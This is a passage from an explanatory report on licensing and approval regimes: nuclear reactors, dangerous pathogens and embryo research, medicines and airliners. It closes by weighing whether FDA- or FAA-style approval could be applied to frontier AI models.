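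In March 2026 the NRC adopted a third route to a licence, for designs that don't resemble today's water-cooled reactors. Applicants can show that their design performs safely instead of meeting detailed requirements written for older designs. In October the NRC set time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for hearings at which the public can contest a licence, depending on how complicated the application is. These hearings often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings will also start before the NRC's staff finish their review. These changes address reasonable complaints without altering the safety standards.

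Other changes mean fewer people look for mistakes. In November the NRC published a rule that would narrow the work of the safety committee Congress had protected after the Fermi affair. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections.

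In March Nilsen reported a plan to cut annual inspection hours by 40% but keep the resident inspectors. Inspecting old plants less will bring new ones into service sooner only if it frees staff for other work. The NRC is also short of experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

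The NRC has also proposed replacing the principle that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 sets of rule changes in progress and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect. They also asked what results would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed.

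Some developers no longer need an NRC licence to build a test reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that seven new designs for very small reactors achieved a chain reaction in 2026, five of them in Department of Energy programmes that replace the NRC licence with the department's own authorisation. The first started less than ten months after the department chose the projects. The department wants these reactors to succeed and also decides whether they are safe, which brings back the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974. The tests so far have mostly involved starting a chain reaction, so they reveal little about how the designs would behave over years of operation. A company that later wants to sell electricity from such a reactor still needs an NRC licence, but it can now use the test results in its application.

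### What made control feasible

Nuclear licensing has lasted partly because the dangerous material is hard to make. During the Second World War, enriching uranium took a building half a mile long at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and enormous amounts of electricity. Governments could control the few enrichment plants and account for what they produced. Modern centrifuges need much less space and power, and several countries have built them in secret, but they are still well beyond the means of an ordinary company or criminal gang.

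Reactors have also been easy to find. The United States has 94 in operation, nearly all of them large, and each stays on one site for decades. A few dozen companies own them. Most of these companies were originally monopolies whose customers had to pay the state-approved price, so they could pass on much of the cost of regulation. They also had nobody to buy an unlicensed reactor from.

Very small reactors would remove some of these advantages. Radiant's reactor produces one megawatt, so it would take about a thousand of them to match one of the new reactors at Vogtle. If each had its own site and two resident inspectors, the NRC would need about 2,000 inspectors for the output of a single large reactor.

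## Biological research: dangerous pathogens and human embryos

A government can track nuclear fuel because few plants can make it, but a microbiologist with one vial of plague bacteria can grow a flask of them within days. Control over biology therefore depends more on the researchers. In the 1970s American biologists drew up their own rules for genetic engineering, and following them soon became a condition of public funding. Since 2002 US law has required permission to keep the most dangerous pathogens. Britain licenses research on human embryos one project at a time under a 1990 Act.

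### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people.

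Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, then called on other scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

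Compliance was fairly easy to get because few laboratories could do the work, they depended on each other for materials and on the same public funders for money, and they had to wait only a few months.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the riskiest experiments for the time being, including any that copied genes from highly dangerous germs. They mostly left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Nearly everyone with a say wanted the research to continue, so the meeting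 was better placed to decide how to do it safely than whether to do it.

### Conditions attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory bench) to P4 (a sealed unit with airlocks). A university that broke them could lose its grants, but companies and privately funded laboratories could ignore them without breaking the law.

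NIH relaxed the Guidelines from 1978 onwards as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria had concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the work, was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary care or a notice to a local committee. Senator Edward Kennedy had proposed a national commission to regulate all such research, including companies' work, but he withdrew his support in 1977 as the new evidence arrived.

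NIH could change the rules quickly in response to evidence because it did not need an Act of Congress. But the experiments had tested whether a weakened strain might become dangerous by accident, so they had little bearing on what would happen if someone tried to make an already dangerous germ worse.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made its own rules rather than leave the matter to Harvard and its funder. Harvard planned a special laboratory for the riskier experiments, and in July 1976 the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a review board of residents, which heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules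 slightly stricter than NIH's, and in February 1977 the council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law. The ordinance required each institution to train its laboratory staff and submit a safety manual to a new biohazards committee. Unlike the Guidelines, it applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research.

By 1981 biotechnology companies were interested in Cambridge, and the council extended its rules. One amendment required laboratories to stay "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects, which the former chairman of the review board said was impossible (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The industry settled there anyway. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that nearby towns copied the Cambridge rules, and that the state's biotechnology council and property developers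 were now asking for them. Companies planning laboratories presumably preferred known rules to the risk of another moratorium. This doesn't prove that strict rules attract business, since Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT.

NIH still enforces its Guidelines through grants. In August 2026 it published a draft replacement that would cover natural germs and toxins as well as genetically altered organisms, and would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). At present an institution registers its biosafety committee with NIH. Under the draft it would have to promise in writing to follow the policy, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years (NIH, 2026). This approval resembles a licence, except that the main penalty would still be the loss of funding. The draft would also allow committees to let one or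 a few members approve low-risk work.

### Select agents

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a large commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The staff became suspicious when he telephoned to ask why the vials were late. Police found them in his car. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order, and he received eighteen months' probation.

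Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now called select agents, and to control their transfer. Laboratories had to register before they sent or received one. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to tell anyone. After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use through the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002.

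The process is in effect a licence, though officials still call it registration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with the agriculture department. A laboratory tells one of the two agencies which agents it wants to hold, what it will do with them, which rooms it will use, and who will have access. It also writes plans for safety, security and emergencies, and names a "responsible official" who answers for compliance. Inspectors visit, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The agencies can refuse, suspend or revoke it, and someone who knowingly keeps a select agent without a certificate can go to prison for up to five years.

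Everyone who handles the agents also needs individual clearance. Applicants send their details and fingerprints to the FBI, which checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution and citizens of countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. These rules would probably have stopped Harris, because he had no real laboratory to register.

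Laboratory controls on dangerous pathogens are much weaker against someone who works in the laboratory. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators, killing five people and making seventeen ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which few laboratories held. The FBI eventually traced them to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who had been helping the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

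No court tested that conclusion, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed it. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it. The committee did not judge the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

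If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, its own checks would not have stopped him. He had no criminal record, and he must have passed the checks, because he kept working with anthrax for several years after FBI clearance became compulsory. A panel of psychiatrists who later read his medical files thought that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that the Army could have discovered it. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess their staff's reliability before giving them access and continue to watch for warning signs. This relies on colleagues reporting one another, which is harder than searching a database but more likely to catch someone whose warning signs don't appear in a criminal record.

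Rules about who may possess a virus also do little to stop someone who can make it from its published genetic sequence. In 2016 Canadian researchers built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post.

### Flu experiments and the funding of dangerous research

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for.

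Both teams already had permission to handle dangerous flu, and the dispute was over whether they should publish. In December 2011 a US government advisory board, which had no power to compel the journals, recommended that they leave out the methods. Officials failed to find a lawful, workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

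The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of dangerous technology and required him to get a licence before sending it to *Science*. The State Department had treated Bernstein's encryption program in much the same way. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, so the case did little to settle whether a biologist needs a licence to publish.

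American officials turned to controlling which experiments they would pay for. In 2014 CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, which covers any work that gives an organism a new ability and is mostly harmless. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review the riskiest proposals. The committee reviewed only a handful in the following years, because NIH decided which ones to refer.

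This gave NIH a conflict of interest like the old Atomic Energy Commission's. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding opponent of such experiments, points out that NIH's leaders defended the flu work in a newspaper in December 2011, before either paper appeared. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, also complains that nobody weighed the risks and benefits before the experiments, and that the government commissioned a full analysis only after the controversy. Supporters of the work can reasonably disagree with him about its value, but both complaints would still apply if it were valuable.

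A May 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have extended the review to more pathogens and more kinds of experiment. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts and saw no practical reason for the delay.

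The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a single national review body examines it, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund it. The body may also check up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not meet the definition. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses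 from false claims.

Like the Guidelines of 1976, the policy does not bind laboratories without federal funding. They are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the policy acknowledges that stopping everyone would take legislation. Without such legislation, a private company can legally do an experiment that would lose a university its grants, unless the select agent rules or another law prevents it. Universities must still report privately funded work of this kind every year. Research done purely on computers is mostly exempt, even if it involves designing a new germ.

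The earlier policies on risky research relied heavily on lists of named germs, which were easy to follow but missed anything unlisted. The new definition covers unlisted dangers, but it makes researchers judge what "could result in significant negative societal consequences". For example, its list of outcomes includes changing which animals a virus can infect, yet vaccine makers have long weakened viruses by growing them in the cells of an unfamiliar species. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for these decisions. Cautious scientists will probably avoid some harmless work too if a mistake can end a career.

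Opinion is divided on whether the ban will make people safer. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes it and says it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said it could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. So far, the ban has prolonged a pause. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects the agency had flagged on hold until the agency wrote its own detailed requirements, which were due within 120 days of the policy.

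### Britain's embryo licences

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a dish, and no British law governed what they did with them. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. Its 1984 report recommended creating a new authority to license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and making it a crime to do either without a licence. Three of the sixteen members opposed all embryo research.

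The committee proposed that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that point. Before the streak forms, the embryo can still split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. The biology did not require a limit of exactly fourteen days, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's practical reason for the number, that "everyone can count up to 14".

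In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected laboratories and approved projects but had no legal power. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. The voluntary scheme had shown MPs that a licensing system could work, though they also had other reasons to change their minds, including a campaign by patients with inherited diseases.

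The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, punishable by up to two years in prison. Keeping one past the fourteen-day limit, which no licence can authorise, carries up to ten years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants the licences. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of its members can be either. The College of Physicians had no such protection against regulatory capture. Unlike NIH, the HFEA also doesn't fund the research it judges.

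A research licence covers one project at one place, for up to three years. It names a "person responsible", who must ensure that the staff are suitable, the equipment is adequate and everyone keeps to the licence's conditions. The HFEA can approve a project only if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as understanding miscarriage or treating infertility, and requires human embryos. Donors must consent. Inspectors visit before the licence starts and periodically afterwards.

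Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, had a licence to study embryos left over from IVF. In September 2015 she applied to renew it and to add gene editing with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. She wanted to switch off particular genes in newly fertilised embryos, starting with OCT4, and see how the embryos developed over their first week. She did not want to use mice because their embryos develop differently from human ones.

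The HFEA inspected Niakan's laboratory and had an outside expert review the proposal. Its licence committee approved the application in January 2016, and the HFEA announced the decision on 1 February. This was the first time a national regulator had approved the editing of human embryos. The committee barred any editing until a separate research ethics committee had agreed. Implanting an edited embryo in a woman was already a crime. In 2017 Niakan's team reported that it had edited 41 embryos, and that those without a working OCT4 gene failed to develop properly. Later work by the same group found unintended damage near the edited gene, which is a strong reason not to use the technique to make babies.

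In 2018, the researcher He Jiankui created babies from gene-edited embryos in China. Chinese guidelines forbade this but set no clear penalty. A court sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine without a licence.

### Changing the fourteen-day limit

For 25 years the limit prevented very little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days and ended the experiments because of the rule. Scientists think studying older embryos could help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*.

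In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive, Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, describes two groups who disagree, those who oppose all embryo research and those who want scientists to learn more about the first fourteen days before going further. Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not done so. The Nuffield Council is reviewing the rule, and in July 2026 the HFEA (2026) expected the council's report that autumn. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, but the new law keeps the fourteen-day limit (Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026)).

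NIH began to relax its Guidelines within about two years of issuing them, but British scientists first reached the limit a decade ago and are still waiting for it to be relaxed.

The delay is partly intentional, because opponents accepted embryo research on the understanding that scientists could not change the statutory limit themselves.

The Act's coverage is also out of date. Researchers can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resemble early embryos. These models fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo, so scientists can grow them without an HFEA licence or a legal time limit. In 2024 British scientists and ethicists wrote a voluntary code for this work, as Berg and other scientists had done for recombinant DNA.

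## Approval before sale: medicines and aircraft

A British embryo licence covers one project in one laboratory, whereas regulators of medicines and airliners approve individual products, so even a company with a perfect record has to get each new drug or aircraft design approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approach approval regulation and defines it by two linked powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it for aircraft.

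### How medicines came to need permission

From 1906, American officials could inspect medicines and remove bad ones from sale, but companies didn't need permission to sell a medicine unless it was a vaccine or similar product. In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* reports that the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell before shipping it, but not whether it was poisonous. Watkins had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining supply. They could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol; selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

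The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could start selling.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. Each new submission restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. There were 17 known cases in the United States. The company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, which did not require the FDA's permission.

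Congress amended the Act in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's clearance before testing a drug on people, and had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act.

### From first trial to withdrawal

A company tests a new drug on animals first, then sends the FDA its results and its plan for human trials. The trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. In Phase 1, the company usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, it tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. The company then submits all its results, and FDA staff take roughly six to ten months to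 decide. Approval covers particular uses, which the label must state.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the harm affects fewer than about one in 1,000 patients. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval, and can change the label, demand more studies or withdraw the drug. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004. A longer trial had shown that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

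Companies are slower to finish studies once they can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a check on 85 studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) cites later research in which more than seven in ten such commitments were late. Before approval, a company loses sales every month it fails to produce evidence, but afterwards it has little to gain from looking for problems with the drug. It still has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because it will need approval for its next drug, and its newest drugs are usually its most profitable.

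### The approval threshold

The FDA can wrongly approve a dangerous drug or wrongly refuse a safe one. Let L be the cost of a wrong approval, B the cost of a wrong refusal, and p the probability, on the evidence so far, that the drug is safe. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and refusing has an expected cost of p × B. Approval is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L < p × B

which rearranges to

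p > L / (L + B)

If a wrong approval costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal, the FDA should approve a drug only when it is more than 90% sure the drug is safe. Suppose a wrong approval costs 9 billion dollars, a wrong refusal costs 1 billion, and the drug is 80% likely to be safe. Approving it has an expected cost of 1.8 billion dollars and refusing it 0.8 billion, so the FDA should refuse the drug even though it is probably safe. The threshold is lower if the drug treats a fatal disease with no other remedy, because a wrong refusal then costs more. It is also lower if the FDA could quickly recall a bad drug, because that would limit the damage.

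Critics think the FDA gives too much weight to the harm from wrong approvals. Officials are blamed when a drug kills people, whereas patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know it existed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. He saw no sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

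Later work supports only part of this. Henry Grabowski and colleagues (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so the amendments cannot explain the whole US decline. Peltzman also seems to have underrated the problem of ineffective medicines. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

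There is better evidence that the FDA used to be too slow. From 1992 it charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from the faster reviews and lost at most 56,000 through drugs that the FDA later withdrew. The gain came mainly from having more staff rather than from accepting weaker evidence. The deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

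By custom, the FDA accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would do patients the least harm, given how deadly each disease is. It was 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, far more lenient than the FDA's standard, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter. One standard for every disease is bound to be too cautious for some patients and too lax for others, much as Shavell found for a single standard of care.

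### Three certificates for an airliner

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, and the factory needs a production certificate to show that it can build the design correctly every time. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a list of requirements called the certification basis, then on a test or analysis for each. Many requirements are precise. For example, once a twin-engined airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks. FAA pilots also test-fly the aircraft.

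Between 2010 and 2024, accidents killed only two passengers on American airlines, which operate millions of flights a year. (In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design was not to blame.) Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit for this record.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. These employees know the aircraft best, but they work for a company that wants it approved. The FAA used to choose them, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office with a staff of about 45. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent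 of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It extended the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967 instead of applying for a new one, so many of the latest rules did not apply to parts it had left unchanged. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air.

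Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as almost the same as older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had regarded MCAS as a minor feature and left much of its approval to Boeing's staff. In the original safety analysis, MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could repeat the movement, but key FAA officials did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

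In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered Boeing's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. Six weeks later the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020.

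Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee a manufacturer picks to do checks on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can override a pilot or act without a command. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical new features. These changes address the main failures in the MAX case. Similar rules would matter just as much for the private verifiers that some AI laws rely on, if developers choose and pay them.

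In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers at the factory had not refitted four bolts. This time the fault was in the factory's quality control, not the plane's design. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificates for these planes itself instead of leaving that to Boeing, but the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been, and the FAA's inspectors did not notice they were missing. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month until its quality control improved.

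### Why AI is a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would work for frontier AI yet, because the industry lacks several things the FDA can take for granted.

The FDA knows what it is approving, since a drug is a particular molecule and one tablet is much like another. AI models are harder to approve because developers and their customers constantly retrain them and connect them to new tools, and any of these changes can make a model more dangerous. Carpenter points to low-rank adaptation, a way to retrain a model with little computing power by adjusting a small number of added parameters. If every adapted version needed approval, the regulator would have far too many to examine, but if none did, dangerous ones would go unexamined. It would also be hard to combine evidence from different versions in the way the FDA combines results from thousands of patients. Aviation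 requires approval only for significant changes to a design, but somebody has to recognise which changes are significant, and the FAA failed to do so with MCAS.

Regulators also know a good deal about how drugs hurt people. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so there are standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its likelihood. Some of the worst possible harms from AI have never happened, and nobody can reliably estimate their likelihood. Testers also tend to check for dangers they have already thought of. Before 2008, for example, official stress tests of the big American mortgage companies did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter suggests that experts write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened yet, as armed forces do in war games. He adds that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule.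 Under the approval threshold, if L is infinite, p would have to be 100%, and the regulator could never approve anything.

A bad medicine mostly harms the people who take it, but the damage from an AI model could spread to countries that never approved it. Strict rules in one country would do little good if developers could move to another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards matter more for AI than for drugs. European drug regulation is an encouraging precedent, as it was once much weaker than American regulation and became stricter over time.

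A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually stays off the market and poses no danger to the public. The model's developer can use it privately, and a thief can copy the file. Approval might therefore have to come before training, when there is no finished product to test.

Carpenter and Ezell think these problems could be overcome, and that approval could work if regulators could define the product, detect large training runs, examine developers closely and rely on the tests. This would be easier with a small number of large companies. Training is expensive, which limits the number of developers, and it requires big data centres that are difficult to hide. Cheaper training methods would weaken these advantages. Carpenter suggests that a government could start with registration and reports of harm, and use what it learned to design stricter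 rules.

Drug regulation developed in this way over most of a century, but many of its lessons came from disasters. After the deaths of 1937, the FDA retrieved the rest of the poisonous medicine, and Congress then changed the law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough AI disaster might leave no chance to recover.

### A scheme from 2024

In August 2024, *Certified Safe* proposed a detailed approval process for AI, based mainly on the type certificate. A new Federal AI Administration would examine any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. No model had reached that level at the time, but some have since.

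Before training, the developer would apply for authorisation. It would describe the model, its training data and the security of the data centre, and forecast how well the model would perform at various points during training. The regulator would check these forecasts as training went on. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, the regulator could demand better security or stop the training. Meanwhile, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements the model must meet, known as the certification basis, and a plan for testing each one.

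After training, the developer would run the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat some of the tests, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model failed, the developer could retrain it or ask for approval for a narrower use. Approval would specify who could use the model and with what safeguards. After release, the developer would have to keep testing the model and report incidents, and the regulator could inspect the company and withdraw approval.

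This scheme handles the risk of theft before release better than ordinary product approval, because it starts before the model exists. The forecasts would also show how well the developer understood its own system. But a developer could protect itself by forecasting a wide range, and the scheme would allow this for unusual models.

*Certified Safe* rates unauthorised training as a fairly easy problem to solve, because regulators can find large data centres. It gives much more weight to the risk that a developer secretly uses an unapproved model inside the company, or gets one model approved and releases another. It also acknowledges that its compute threshold would become less useful as training methods improved. For example, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

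The biggest gap in *Certified Safe* is that it does not say what a model would have to do to pass. The FAA has thousands of detailed requirements, based on decades of flights and accidents. An AI regulator could copy the FAA's procedure in a year or two, but it would have to write most of the standards from scratch.

### Whether tests of AI models could support approval

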